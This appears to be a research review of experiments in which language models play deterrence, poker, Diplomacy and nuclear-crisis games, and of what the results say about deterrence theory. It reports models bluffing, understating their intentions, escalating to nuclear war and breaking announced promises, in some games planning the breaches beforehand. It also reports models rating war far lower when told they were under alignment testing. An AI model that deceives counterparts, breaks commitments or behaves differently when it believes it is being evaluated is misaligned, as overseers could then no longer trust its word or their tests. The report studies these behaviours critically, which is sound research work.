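The models escalated more when the prompt presented an American takeover of Greenland as a real possibility. The share of escalatory actions rose from 10.7% to 28.6%. These actions included military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive statements and threats to leave the alliance. All eight models' scores also rose on a broader index that added broken commitments and norm violations. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the least and Kimi K2.6 the most.

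Adl and Williams argue that coercion both breaks norms and provokes anger. But a prompt that makes a takeover seem likely also gives each player a reason to expect pressure from others, and preparing for that pressure could be a best reply.

The escalation rate was 10.9% when the prompt emphasised international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. This was almost the same as the rate with the neutral prompt, so the legal wording did not make the models more peaceful. Adl and Williams describe the result as a sharp reduction, but it is one only in comparison with the coercive prompt.

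A fairer test of whether legal wording can counteract coercive wording is to use both at once. Adl and Williams presumably did this in their mixed condition, but they do not report its escalation rate, which can be roughly estimated from their other figures. The overall rate was 22.2% in one version of the game and 16.1% in another, where Russia acted as a spoiler. If the two versions had about the same number of games, the rate in the mixed condition must have been around 25%, so the legal wording would have removed only a small part of the effect of the coercive wording.

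## Bluffing and the gap between what models announce and what they do

Language models often act differently from how they said they would, but many of these mismatches are not the bluffs that deterrence theory describes. In games simple enough to calculate how often a player should bluff, the tested models range from almost never bluffing to bluffing most of the time, and none clearly follows the equilibrium.

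### How often a weak defender should bluff

Suppose that a share t of defenders is resolute and would fight a challenger, while the rest are weak and would back down. A challenger gains g from a defender who backs down and loses c against one who fights. Resolute defenders always threaten to fight, and weak ones make the same threat with probability β. Of all the threats a challenger hears, the share that is genuine is

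r = t/(t + (1 − t)β).

A challenger is indifferent between attacking and holding back when r = g/(g + c), the threshold from the start of the report. Solving for β gives

β = tc/((1 − t)g).

If g equals c and 20% of defenders are resolute, weak defenders should bluff 25% of the time. Out of 100 defenders, the 20 resolute ones threaten and mean it, and 20 of the 80 weak ones bluff. Half of all threats are then bluffs, which leaves the challenger indifferent about attacking. Challengers would attack despite the threats if weak defenders bluffed more, but they would back down at every threat if weak defenders bluffed less, and a weak defender could then gain by bluffing more.

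If the share of resolute defenders is above the challenger's threshold, the formula gives a number above 1, which means that weak defenders can always bluff and still be believed. In the island example, where the challenger gains 3 or loses 12, weak defenders should bluff 44% of the time if a tenth of defenders are resolute. If the loss rises to 57, they should always bluff. As in chicken, a player's equilibrium rate depends on the *other* side's payoffs.

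### Free talk and costly signals

A weak defender will bluff only some of the time if bluffing and staying silent are equally good. Let the prize be worth w to a weak defender, and let backing down after a threat cost k, perhaps in reputation. Silence invites an attack and pays 0. If challengers attack with probability x after a threat, bluffing pays (1 − x)w − xk, which is 0 when

x = w/(w + k).

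With w = 4 and k = 12, challengers attack after a quarter of threats. With k = 1, they attack after 80%. If a weak defender has nothing to lose by threatening, k is 0 and challengers always attack. The defender would then always threaten, so a threat would carry no information and would deter no one who would have attacked without it.

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to make a threat costly. One is an "audience cost", which the defender bears only if it backs down, like k above. When this cost is small, weak defenders bluff part of the time, and the chance of an attack after a threat is again w/(w + k). A large enough audience cost ends bluffing, either because weak defenders stop making the threat or because they would rather fight than back down.

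The other way to signal resolve is to spend money before any challenge, for example on a military exercise. A resolute defender has to spend as much as a weak one would gain by imitating it. If the prize is worth 0.8 to a weak defender and a believed signal deters 40% of challengers, that amount is 0.32. Challengers can then tell the two types apart, so wars occur only when a challenger that nothing could deter meets a resolute defender. Small audience costs lead to more war, because challengers test threats that might be bluffs and some of those threats are real.

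### A signalling game with a known answer

Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested seven models in a game that penalizes failed bluffs. Each player receives a private value from 1 to 6 and claims a value at least that high. The higher claim earns 3 points. Each player also chooses the lowest opposing claim it will challenge. If the challenged claim is a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If it is honest, the challenger loses 2 and the honest player gains 2.

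A challenger therefore breaks even when one claim in three is a bluff. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed, a player with a 1 always bluffs, claiming 5 or 6 with equal probability. A player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, and a player with 3 or more tells the truth. Players with a 1, 2 or 3 thus bluff two-thirds of the time, and players overall bluff a third of the time.

The models bluffed at rates from 10.9% to 73.2%, compared with the benchmark of two-thirds. Even the models near the benchmark were probably not playing the equilibrium. Every model that Pechon-Elkins and Chun could test on the equilibrium's rules for which values should bluff broke those rules. They also predicted new choices at least as well by assuming that each model had its own fixed tendency to bluff as by using any equilibrium they tried.

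A model's average bluffing rate can be misleading because it may depend on how the prompt is worded. GPT-4o mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original wording and 65% to 67% under the alternatives, although the payoffs were the same. Claude Haiku bluffed about 59% of the time under every wording. GPT-4o mini's higher rates almost exactly matched the equilibrium rate, so a researcher who tested only one of the alternative wordings might have concluded that the model had worked out the equilibrium strategy.

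These figures correct an error in the study's first release, where a limit on answer length caused some models to return nothing and the software silently filled in a fixed move. Pechon-Elkins and Chun don't claim that their equilibrium is the only one, so a model that departs from it could in principle be playing another equilibrium.

### Poker

Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, also has a known bluffing rate. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) explains that two players each put in one chip, receive a jack, queen or king, and play a single round of betting. Suppose you hold the queen and your opponent bets one more chip, either with the king or as a bluff with the jack. Compared with folding, calling gains you 3 chips against the jack and loses you 1 against the king. Calling and folding are equally good when a quarter of these bets are bluffs, so your opponent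 should bet the jack a third as often as the king.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) and several other studies use full-size poker. *Skill Issue* (2026) tested small open models on the three-card game in many languages. Gemma bet the king at least 92% of the time. In equilibrium, a player who does that also bluffs with the jack about 31% of the time, but Gemma did so at most 2.4% of the time. An opponent who noticed could fold the queen whenever Gemma bet, and Gemma would win less with its kings.

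Gemma also bet the queen between 42% and 63% of the time, depending on the language. In equilibrium a player never bets the queen, because an opponent holding the king will call and one holding the jack will fold. Gemma was therefore willing to bet without the best card, but it chose the wrong card to bet. Qwen3-4B played more aggressively, and its rate of bluffing varied more between languages.

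Full-size poker is harder to compare with equilibrium because studies often report how many hands a model plays instead of how often it bluffs. In the two-player games of *Game Arena* (2026), GPT-5 mini raised with 98.3% of its hands when it acted first and had the worst losses of ten models. GPT-5.2 raised with 91.7% and won the most. These rates are too similar to explain such different results, so most of the difference probably came from later decisions. Playing styles varied widely at the larger tables of *Poker Arena* (2026), where Gemini voluntarily entered 14.8% of pots and GPT 32.0%. Claude's rate was between theirs, and it won the most chips.

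*GTO Wizard Benchmark* compared models with a poker program that plays close to equilibrium. GPT-5.3 raised and folded at the wrong frequencies. The paper also says that recent models are probably easy to exploit because they choose deterministically and hardly consider the range of hands each player could hold. That range matters for bluffing because a bluff works only if the same bet could plausibly come from a strong hand.

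*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) offers the explanation that public writing about poker mostly gives reasons for playing a single hand, while equilibrium is about how often to take each action across all hands. A model can therefore give a sensible argument for every bet and still bluff at the wrong rate. Models can also misjudge how often their opponents bluff. In Liar's Poker, where players make rising bids about hidden digits, *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) found that OpenAI's models bid deterministically and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing.

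### Understatement in Payne's nuclear crises

In Payne's tournament, models could announce one action and take another without any direct penalty. The table compares announcements with actions, counting them as a match if they were within 50 points of each other on Payne's hidden scale. The last column shows the share of assessments in which opponents rated the model's recent signals highly credible.

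| Model | Matched | Did more than announced | Did less than announced | Rated highly credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 21% |

Claude's signals matched its actions in 84% of low-level cases (scores below 200). But its actions went further than its signals in 70% of middle-level cases (200 to 500) and 60% of high-level cases. Its actions fell short of its signals in only 3% of middle-level cases and no high-level cases.

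This is understatement, the opposite of a bluff, though Payne calls it deception. A defender bluffs by claiming more resolve than it has so that the challenger will stay away, while understatement hides resolve that might have deterred the challenger. Understatement makes sense only for a player who would rather catch the opponent unprepared, and Payne's rules rewarded this by giving territory to the side with the stronger action. GPT-5.2 more often did less than it announced, which is closer to bluffing in the usual sense.

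It is doubtful, however, that understatement could surprise an opponent on the turn it was made. Payne describes signals in one part of the appendix as communication within the turn, but writes in another that opponents saw a signal only on the next turn, next to the action that followed it. If the second description is right, an opponent learned of Claude's mild announcement and its harsh action at the same time, so signals could affect only a model's reputation.

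The measure also produces part of the contrast between Claude's low and high levels. Options near the bottom of the scale are close together, so announcing large military exercises (40) and then launching a full-scale assault (80) counts as a match. Between 200 and 500, every option is at least 75 points from the next, so a one-step difference counts as a mismatch. Payne also appears to group cases by the action taken. If so, unusually strong actions would tend to exceed their signals even if the gaps were random. These problems could explain some of the pattern, but probably not a difference as large as 70% versus 3%.

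There were also few nuclear actions. Claude's overall rates are consistent with its rates at each level only if about 77% of its actions were low-level, 17% middle-level and 6% high-level. Claude made roughly 190 choices, so the 60% figure is based on about a dozen of them.

### Whether opponents learned to read the signals

In equilibrium, a player's beliefs after a signal must match what the sender goes on to do. Claude's opponents should therefore have expected it to escalate at least as far as its nuclear signals indicated. Payne reports that they failed to adapt, although their prompts listed Claude's recent signals and actions side by side. They rated Claude's signals as credible about as often as GPT-5.2's, even though when actions differed from signals, Claude tended to do more than it had signaled and GPT-5.2 less.

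The forecasts are more mixed than the honesty ratings. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' actions by 43 points on average, which fits Payne's account, but Gemini overestimated them by 55, and Claude was nearly right on average. Payne doesn't report these errors separately for each opponent, so we can't tell how well GPT-5.2 and Gemini predicted Claude's actions.

Opponents also had little to learn from, because each game started afresh and Claude took only about three middle- or high-level actions per game. A player learning from experience could reasonably miss the pattern, whereas equilibrium assumes that players already know each other's strategies.

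Opponents de-escalated about as often after GPT-5.2's explicit conditional threats (27% of 241) as after Claude's (29% of 34). Payne argues that GPT-5.2's failure to act on its threats taught opponents to discount them, but any loss of credibility hardly showed in how often opponents backed down.

### A true signal that looked like deception

Payne's most dramatic example of deception is a game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini in a scenario about the survival of each government. In Payne's account, GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint and then exploited it with a devastating strike on turn 19. The last three turns went as follows:

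| Turn | GPT-5.2's signal | GPT-5.2's choice | Resulting action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 175, move nuclear weapons forward | 175 | 175 |
| 18 | 350, nuclear threat | 80, conventional assault | 80 |
| 19 | 725, several tactical nuclear strikes | 725 | 1,000, all-out nuclear war |

On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose the action it had announced. The simulation's accident rule then raised that action to all-out nuclear war, which caused the entire 275-point gap between signal and action. The only false signal of the three was an ordinary bluff on turn 18. If Payne's other statistics also use the action after an accident, they count some accidents as cases where a model understated what it would do.

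Gemini did disbelieve GPT-5.2. It predicted an all-out conventional effort, citing its opponent's record of saying one thing and doing another. But if signals became visible only on the following turn, Gemini could not have read the truthful signal before choosing, and was instead discounting GPT-5.2's earlier signals, including the bluff on turn 18.

Bluffing usually makes later warnings less believable, as it did here. We can't tell from one game whether Gemini discounted the signals too much. If GPT-5.2 had followed through on one nuclear signal in five, a conventional attack would still have been the best guess, even though it turned out to be wrong.

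### Messages that arrived too late

Non-binding messages seemed to prevent some wars in Chupilkin's attack game. When agents did not know which period was last, 42.5% of games with messages ended in war, compared with 65% of games without them. The rate fell from 90% to 50% for Gemini, from 75% to 30% for GPT-5 Mini, and from 95% to 90% for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet never went to war, with or without messages.

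Of the 34 wars that remained, 27 had a single attacker. Chupilkin infers that communication is especially good at preventing mutual first strikes. But fewer attacks would by themselves produce much of the shift toward single attackers, because two attacks would be less likely to coincide. If copies of each model attacked independently, at a rate that fits that model's share of wars, about 22 of the 34 wars would have had one attacker.

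Wars in which both agents attacked fell from 27 without messages to 7 with them, but one-sided wars went from 25 to 27. More agents held back when they had messages, so each agent that held back was less likely to be attacked (23%, compared with 31% without messages).

The content of the messages can't explain most of the drop in wars. Agents could read a message only in the period after it was sent, so neither agent could read anything in period 1. Wars beginning in that period still fell from 51 to 33, and those 33 were all but one of the 34 wars. One GPT-5 agent announced in its message that it was attacking now, but the other agent could not have read this in time.

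Agents may have acted differently just because they knew they would be able to talk later. An agent has more reason to get through the first period if it expects messages to prevent conflict afterwards. The prompt's mention of messages may also have suggested that agents were expected to cooperate. An experimenter could separate these explanations from the effect of the messages themselves by letting agents talk before period 1 and, in some games, replacing their messages with irrelevant text.

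In theory, free talk can reduce war in this game by helping players settle on peace when both peace and war are equilibria. A promise not to attack is worth keeping if the other side believes it and the game is likely to continue. But an agent that planned to attack would make the same promise, so the promise is not evidence of peaceful intentions.

A weak defender's threat to fight is different, because the defender would not want to carry it out if attacked. Messages that don't affect payoffs can help players coordinate on something both want, but they can't show which defenders are resolute. They also should not prevent war when selfish players know which period is last, because attacking in that period gives a higher payoff whatever anyone has said. Combining messages with a known last period would test this, but Chupilkin did not do so.

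GPT-5 agents tried to make peace safer by proposing a rule that anyone who wanted to stop cooperating should announce it one period ahead, so that both would attack together. But an agent that has decided to attack does better by surprising the other, so a selfish agent would have no reason to give the warning.

### Broken promises

Models often depart from cooperative announcements in other games. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six one-round games. After being told what every player had announced, the models chose a different action from the one they had announced in 56.6% of cases.

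This is a poor measure of dishonesty, because the researchers assigned the announcements. They used every possible combination, including ones a model might never have chosen. Breaking an announcement can also be the equilibrium choice. In the public goods game, for example, a selfish player should break any promise to contribute.

In *When Agents Lie* (2026), the models made their own announcements. Each of three models kept nearly all its commitments in some games and broke nearly all of them in others. In the games with the most broken commitments, models had planned over 90% of the breaches before announcing the commitment. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteer's dilemma, where it had planned only 4.5% of its breaches. Llama sometimes broke a commitment in order to cooperate, so a high breach rate did not always mean exploitation.

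Promises can matter more in the board game Diplomacy, where up to seven players compete for control of Europe, negotiate in public or private, and then submit their orders at the same time. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) tracked the promises of four models from 2025 over eight games each. The models broke between 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi K2) of their promises. Differences in the kinds of promises they made explain little of this gap. If Kimi had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

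All four models broke about 60% to 78% of their promises to join an attack or support another player's units, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. But promises of neutrality are also easier to keep, because a player can keep them by doing nothing, while promises to attack or support require a specific, valid order.

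The study counted a failure to act as a broken promise, but some of these failures may have been mistakes. In the same project's benchmark, the game rejected between 6% and 14% of models' orders as invalid. Before the researchers improved the prompts, Mistral-Small told its units to stay in place 58.9% of the time. A model that did this would break many promises to attack without intending to deceive anyone. Two instances of GPT-4o identified the promises and judged whether the model had kept them. Reliability checks found only moderate agreement between judges.

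There is also some evidence of strategy, since models broke more promises to their immediate neighbours, which are natural allies early in the game and rivals later. Nobody has calculated an equilibrium rate of betrayal for Diplomacy, so these figures can't show whether the models betrayed each other too often or too rarely.

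## What the experiments can say about deterrence theory

These experiments are much better evidence about language models than about states. Few of them test the central claim of rational deterrence theory, even for models. Those that come closest to testing it have mixed results.

### Three uses of the results

People could use these results as evidence about states, about models that advise people, or about models acting as agents that someone might want to deter, and each use requires different assumptions.

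To learn about states from language models, we would have to assume that the models respond to threats roughly as governments do. If a more credible threat made both models and governments more likely to back down, researchers could still use models to predict the direction of an effect, even if the two escalated at different rates. But researchers would have to check this against human behaviour. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so the closest available comparisons are laboratory experiments and wargames with human players.

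Results about models as advisers are useful if a model gives similar advice in an experiment and in a government office, where it might read long intelligence reports and answer follow-up questions. Their usefulness also depends on what officials do with the advice. Jensen and colleagues asked models for recommendations, but the study had no officials to accept or reject them.

Experiments on language models can inform efforts to deter AI agents even if the models don't behave like people. Someone who wants to deter a rival's trading agent from breaking an agreement needs to know whether that agent's choices change with the likelihood and size of the punishment. An experiment can measure this directly if the deployed agent uses a similar model and similar instructions, detects the threat, and treats it as credible.

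### Whether the theory is about choices or reasoning

In 1989 the political scientists Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal defended rational deterrence theory in the journal *World Politics*. They argued that the theory predicts what states do and doesn't have to describe how leaders think. On this view, a leader who never weighs probabilities doesn't count against the theory, as long as states generally hold back when threats are credible and severe.

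Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein replied in the same issue that leaders often challenge an opponent because they feel driven to it, for example by trouble at home. Such leaders may persuade themselves that the defender won't fight, so even a credible threat can fail. Robert Jervis objected that the theory's predictions depend on values and beliefs that it takes as given. To apply the threshold r < g/(g + c), researchers have to supply the challenger's gain (g), its loss (c) and its estimate of the probability of resistance (r). If they infer all three from the decision afterwards, they can make the theory fit any decision.

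Suppose a model explains backward induction correctly and then cooperates in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma. Achen and Snidal could ignore the explanation and count the choice as a failure of the theory's prediction for a selfish player. They could also say that the model values something besides its own points, but without separate evidence for that, Jervis's objection would apply.

Lebow, Stein and Jervis could point to the same model as proof that a player can know the strategic argument without acting on it. However, the model's written argument may have had no influence on its choice. Chupilkin, whose agents recited backward induction in the attack game, cautions that such explanations are text generated under instructions and don't give direct access to a psychological state. An experimenter could test whether the argument influences the choice by replacing it with a different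 argument before the model chooses and seeing whether the choice changes.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a game where players could pay to prevent a shared disaster. When asked separately, several models correctly identified whether paying was worthwhile at a given level of risk, but in the game they paid about the same at every level.

For someone trying to deter such a model, the losses it incurs matter more than its knowledge. Its reasoning becomes important when the deterrer has to predict its behaviour in an untested situation.

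### What a 25% retreat rate leaves open

In Payne's tournament, opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions, and Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. But the tournament included no matched games in which a state in the same position made no threat, so we can't tell whether the threats changed what opponents did.

The following invented figures show why this matters. Each column describes what opponents do in 100 identical situations.

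| Opponent's next move | With a threat | Without a threat, case A | Without a threat, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retreats | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Stays at the same level | 50 | 10 | 70 |
| Escalates | 25 | 65 | 5 |

The threat prevents 40 escalations in case A and causes 20 in case B. The retreat rate is 25% in every column, so a researcher who counted only retreats would miss both effects.

Comparing turns with and without threats in the existing games could also be misleading, because models may direct most of their threats at determined opponents. Suppose models threaten 75 determined opponents, of whom 15 retreat, and 25 hesitant ones, of whom 10 retreat. In another 100 turns without threats, 1 of 25 determined opponents retreats and 27 of 75 hesitant ones do. The overall retreat rate is then 25% with threats and 28% without, even though both kinds of opponent retreat more often when threatened.

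Threats would then appear to make retreat less likely, even though they raised the retreat rate from 4% to 20% among determined opponents and from 36% to 40% among hesitant ones. To avoid this problem, an experimenter could pause a game, copy it, and continue some copies with a threat and others without. Historians can't do this with real crises, so it is one of the main advantages of using models.

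### Games that start in a crisis

Political scientists distinguish between general deterrence, which keeps a state from seriously considering an attack, and immediate deterrence, which is meant to stop a challenge already taking shape. Payne's games can test only immediate deterrence, because they all begin in a crisis, with State Alpha assigned the role of aggressor.

General deterrence can work very well even if threats usually fail in a crisis. Suppose states have 1,000 opportunities to attack, and general deterrence deters them in 950. In the other 50, they start a crisis, then retreat when threatened in 12 cases and don't in 38. Deterrence has failed in 3.8% of all cases, but a researcher who studied only the crises would find a failure rate of 76%. Achen and Snidal raised this objection to case studies of deterrence, since successful deterrence often leaves no crisis to study.

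The states that remain have already seen the defender's visible strength and challenged the defender anyway, so they probably want the prize more than other states do or doubt that the defender will fight. The political scientist James Fearon argued that this kind of selection can make military strength look unimportant once a crisis begins, even if that strength prevented many other crises.

Payne's models did not select themselves in this way, because the experimenter put them in the crisis. But a model may escalate because its assigned role seems to require it. In one game, Claude wrote that its role as aggressor meant it had to press its advantage decisively. The rules also rewarded the stronger action and did not state the harm nuclear war would do, so it is hard to tell whether a model escalated because deterrence failed or because it was following instructions.

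Chupilkin's attack game begins at peace, and either agent can choose not to attack. But a victim can't retaliate, so neither agent can threaten punishment. A better test of general deterrence would give both sides a safe and valuable peace, let one of them attack, and vary how likely the other is to retaliate.

Payne also argues that credibility can speed up conflict, which would support Lebow's criticism of deterrence theory. The evidence is three games, each between two copies of the same model. The Claude copies, which rated each other as highly credible, used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and finished on turn 7. The GPT-5.2 copies also found each other credible, but they played the restrained 40-turn game described earlier. The Gemini copies, which had little credibility, took a nuclear-level action on turn 1. Credibility therefore doesn't explain the differences in speed, and the Claude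 and GPT-5.2 pairs also played different scenarios.

Another of Payne's findings fits rational deterrence theory better than Payne suggests. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline that it played against other models, despite having 57% of total nuclear strength. Payne presents this as a challenge to structural realism, the view that material power largely determines how states fare. In deterrence theory, a powerful arsenal does not deter an opponent who is sure that its owner will not use it.

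### Data about models, or about people?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide data about language models and very little about human conflict. They see wargames as a way to study human judgement, so replacing the human players removes what the game was meant to study. Human players bring professional experience and habits that they may never mention in an interview, and they can explain their decisions in a discussion afterwards.

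Panda and Reddie also think escalation is unsurprising given the texts that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy concentrate on threats, commitment and resolve, and far less writing covers how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after limited use. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them. They express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from those doubts.

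(Panda and Reddie describe Payne as suggesting that training on human feedback makes models escalate. Payne's hypothesis is the opposite, that this training holds GPT-5.2 back.)

Payne answers part of this criticism in advance. Each model played both states, and the three models behaved very differently when given the same leader profiles and scenarios. Payne takes this as evidence that the Cold War setting did not dictate the results.

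That is a reasonable answer to the charge that the scenario dictated each model's behaviour, but a weaker one to the point about training texts. Models from different companies learn from many of the same books and articles, which could give them a common bias despite their differences. Such a bias could explain why none of Payne's models made a concession, but so could the prompts' warnings against backing down. An experimenter could separate the explanations by removing the warnings and replacing the military crisis with a price war between two companies. If the models began to make concessions only when the military setting disappeared, training texts about strategy would be a more likely cause.

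The disagreement about human behaviour remains unresolved. In *Shall we play a game*, a King's College London feature article about the tournament, Payne writes that there is a lot to learn from it about human reasoning as well as about models. The paper's claim is more cautious, because it depends on calibrating models against known patterns of human reasoning. The tournament had no human players, so it can't provide that calibration.

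Chupilkin argues more modestly that researchers can use games like the attack game to examine how a theory works and to find ideas worth testing elsewhere, but that the results are not direct evidence of how states would behave. There is still a risk of circularity, because Gemini had presumably learned the theory from text, as its reasoning mentioned backward induction and subgame perfection. When a model has learned a theory, behavior that matches the theory's predictions offers little independent support for it as an account of governments.

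### How models compare with people

People depart from equilibrium too, so a model could be a good substitute for a person without playing an equilibrium. It would have to depart in the same direction and under the same conditions as people do.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews fifteen studies comparing models with people in strategic games and finds that the models were consistently fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. But cooperating more in a prisoner's dilemma takes a player further from equilibrium, so a model would fit this description whether it cooperated more or less than people did.

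The evidence is also thinner than the number of studies suggests. According to Teo's table, two of the fifteen studies had no human players, and several others took their human figures from earlier publications. Teo could rarely find how large the difference between models and people was. In one exception, GPT-3.5, now a very old model, cooperated in 65% of one-round prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people.

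Teo suggests that people deviate from a game's standard solution because their ability to calculate is limited, whereas models retrieve that solution from their training texts. This could explain why models come closer than people to equilibrium in the beauty contest, where players try to guess a fraction of the average guess. It doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people in the prisoner's dilemma, where the standard solution is to defect.

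More capable models may be worse substitutes for people. In an ultimatum-game study included in Teo's review, Kitadai and colleagues found that agents with better reasoning were closer to the theoretical solution than to human results. People may also play differently against machines. Barak and Costa-Gomes, also in the review, found that people in a beauty contest chose lower numbers, closer to equilibrium, against language models than against other people. A threat that works between two governments might therefore have a different effect when one side knows that a model is making the other's decisions.

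Bin Tareaf compared whole patterns of play and found that models resembled people mainly at the start. In a public goods game, eight of eleven models contributed close to the human average in the first round. None matched people's contributions at the end, and none cooperated at rates within the usual human range in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This is a serious problem for research on deterrence, because threats and reputations work over the course of play.

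### How much the wording matters

Small changes in a prompt can alter how willing a model seems to start a war and which considerations influence it. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios combined high or low values for five factors: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian casualties, military casualties and economic cost. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with an extra sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

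That sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's average fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's went from 26.8 to almost zero. The probability of success had the largest effect on ratings for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 of the 20 with it.

An official who relied on an openly labelled safety test could therefore get the wrong idea of the advice a model would give in ordinary use. But the sentence that revealed the test also mentioned human values, which the models may have taken as an instruction to consider them. Chupilkin acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of this mention from the effect of knowing about the test. Telling some models only that they were being tested would help separate the two.

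Bin Tareaf distinguished changes that add information from changes that only present the same information differently. Adding information, such as by giving an agent a selfish persona or describing the options in moral terms, affected behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. Changing only the presentation affected it in 8 of 71, but some of those effects were very large. One model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points when two actions swapped places in a list.

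Older models could also react strongly to a change of language. Huynh and colleagues found in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* that models with lower penalties when the prisoner's dilemma was in English tended to have higher ones when it was in Vietnamese, and vice versa.

Chupilkin defends the attack game against this kind of objection by arguing that no study can cover every possible wording. The main results held for each of the four models separately, so one unusual model probably didn't produce them. But all four received the same wording, so their agreement doesn't rule out that the wording affected the results. Swapping the order of "attack" and "do nothing" would have been an easy check that left the game unchanged.

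### Varying the cost and chance of punishment

A defender can deter an attack by making it less likely to succeed, which strategists call denial, or by making it more harmful to the attacker, which they call punishment. Chupilkin's war ratings suggest that denial has more influence on models. Without the extra sentence, changing the probability of success from low to high raised the rating by 1.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings varied). High military casualties lowered it by 0.33 and high economic cost by 0.29.

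These effects are in the direction deterrence theory predicts, but their sizes are hard to compare because the prompt gave no numbers. A model's answers may reflect a large change in the chance of success and a small change in cost. The costs were also forecasts by analysts, and no opponent threatened to impose them.

*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025), an earlier experiment with numbers, found a similar pattern in GPT-4o mini. The model's willingness to invade was about 23 points higher out of 100 when the chance of victory was at least 70% than when it was at most 30%. Heavy military deaths, civilian deaths and economic damage each lowered it by about 5 to 10 points, and they mattered more when victory was likely and the public supported the war. This fits a threshold model, because a challenger who is already unwilling to attack needs no further deterring. But a rating can rise gradually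 even if the decision switches at a threshold, so neither experiment can show the point at which a model would actually attack.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues came closer to testing a threshold in their game about a shared disaster. Six players each started with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, everyone lost their remaining units with probability p. If all six contribute their fair share of 20, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, so the two outcomes are equally good when

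20 = 40(1 − p), so p = 1/2.

When the risk is below 1/2, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. Above 1/2, the group can reach the target in equilibrium, but contributing nothing remains an equilibrium as long as the risk is below 1, because one player can't reach the target alone. Four of the five models contributed roughly the fair share at every positive risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero.

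The researchers originally told the models that the group "must" reach the target and hinted at an equal split. More neutral wording made little difference. When they added that only the player's own payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from low contributions at low risk to the fair share at high risk. So the stated probability of disaster had little influence on most of these models, even when their goal was clear. But the disaster happened by chance, and a model might respond differently to an opponent who chose whether to punish it.

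In the public goods game with Qwen 2.5 described earlier, Teo did include punishment by other players, along with a matched condition without it. When punishment was available, people contributed about 12 more tokens in the last round (the maximum contribution was 20), while the models contributed 0.25 to 2.32 fewer.

This doesn't necessarily show that the models ignored punishment. Players who contributed more were generally punished more, so a selfish player had no reason to be generous. The 32-billion-parameter version did aim its punishment at low contributors, but its contributions didn't rise either. That result is better evidence that models respond weakly to punishment, but it comes from only one old model.

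Models can also respond to threats that should have no effect. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) reports preliminary tests in which some models never gave in to threats, while even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. A model that yields equally to both is easy to coerce, but its behaviour isn't evidence that it weighs the threatened harm. The researchers dealt with this by instructing the models not to give in to pointless threats.

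None of these experiments included the threshold test described at the start of the report, which varies only the chance of a deliberate reprisal.

### Which models researchers have tested

The experiments most relevant to deterrence used models of very different ages:

| Experiment | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Payne's nuclear crises | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Adl and Williams's Greenland game | Eight, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 |
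| Chupilkin's war ratings | Twenty, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 |
| Huynh, Pham and colleagues' disaster game | GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B |
| Teo's punishment test | Qwen 2.5 |

None of these experiments covers the newer generations of models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released. The most recent models in the table had the simplest military task, which was to give a single rating without facing an opponent. Payne's long nuclear crises used older models, and the disaster game used versions of Grok and Qwen that don't reason before answering. These results therefore can't show whether the newest reasoning models would respond to a credible threat of punishment in a long crisis.
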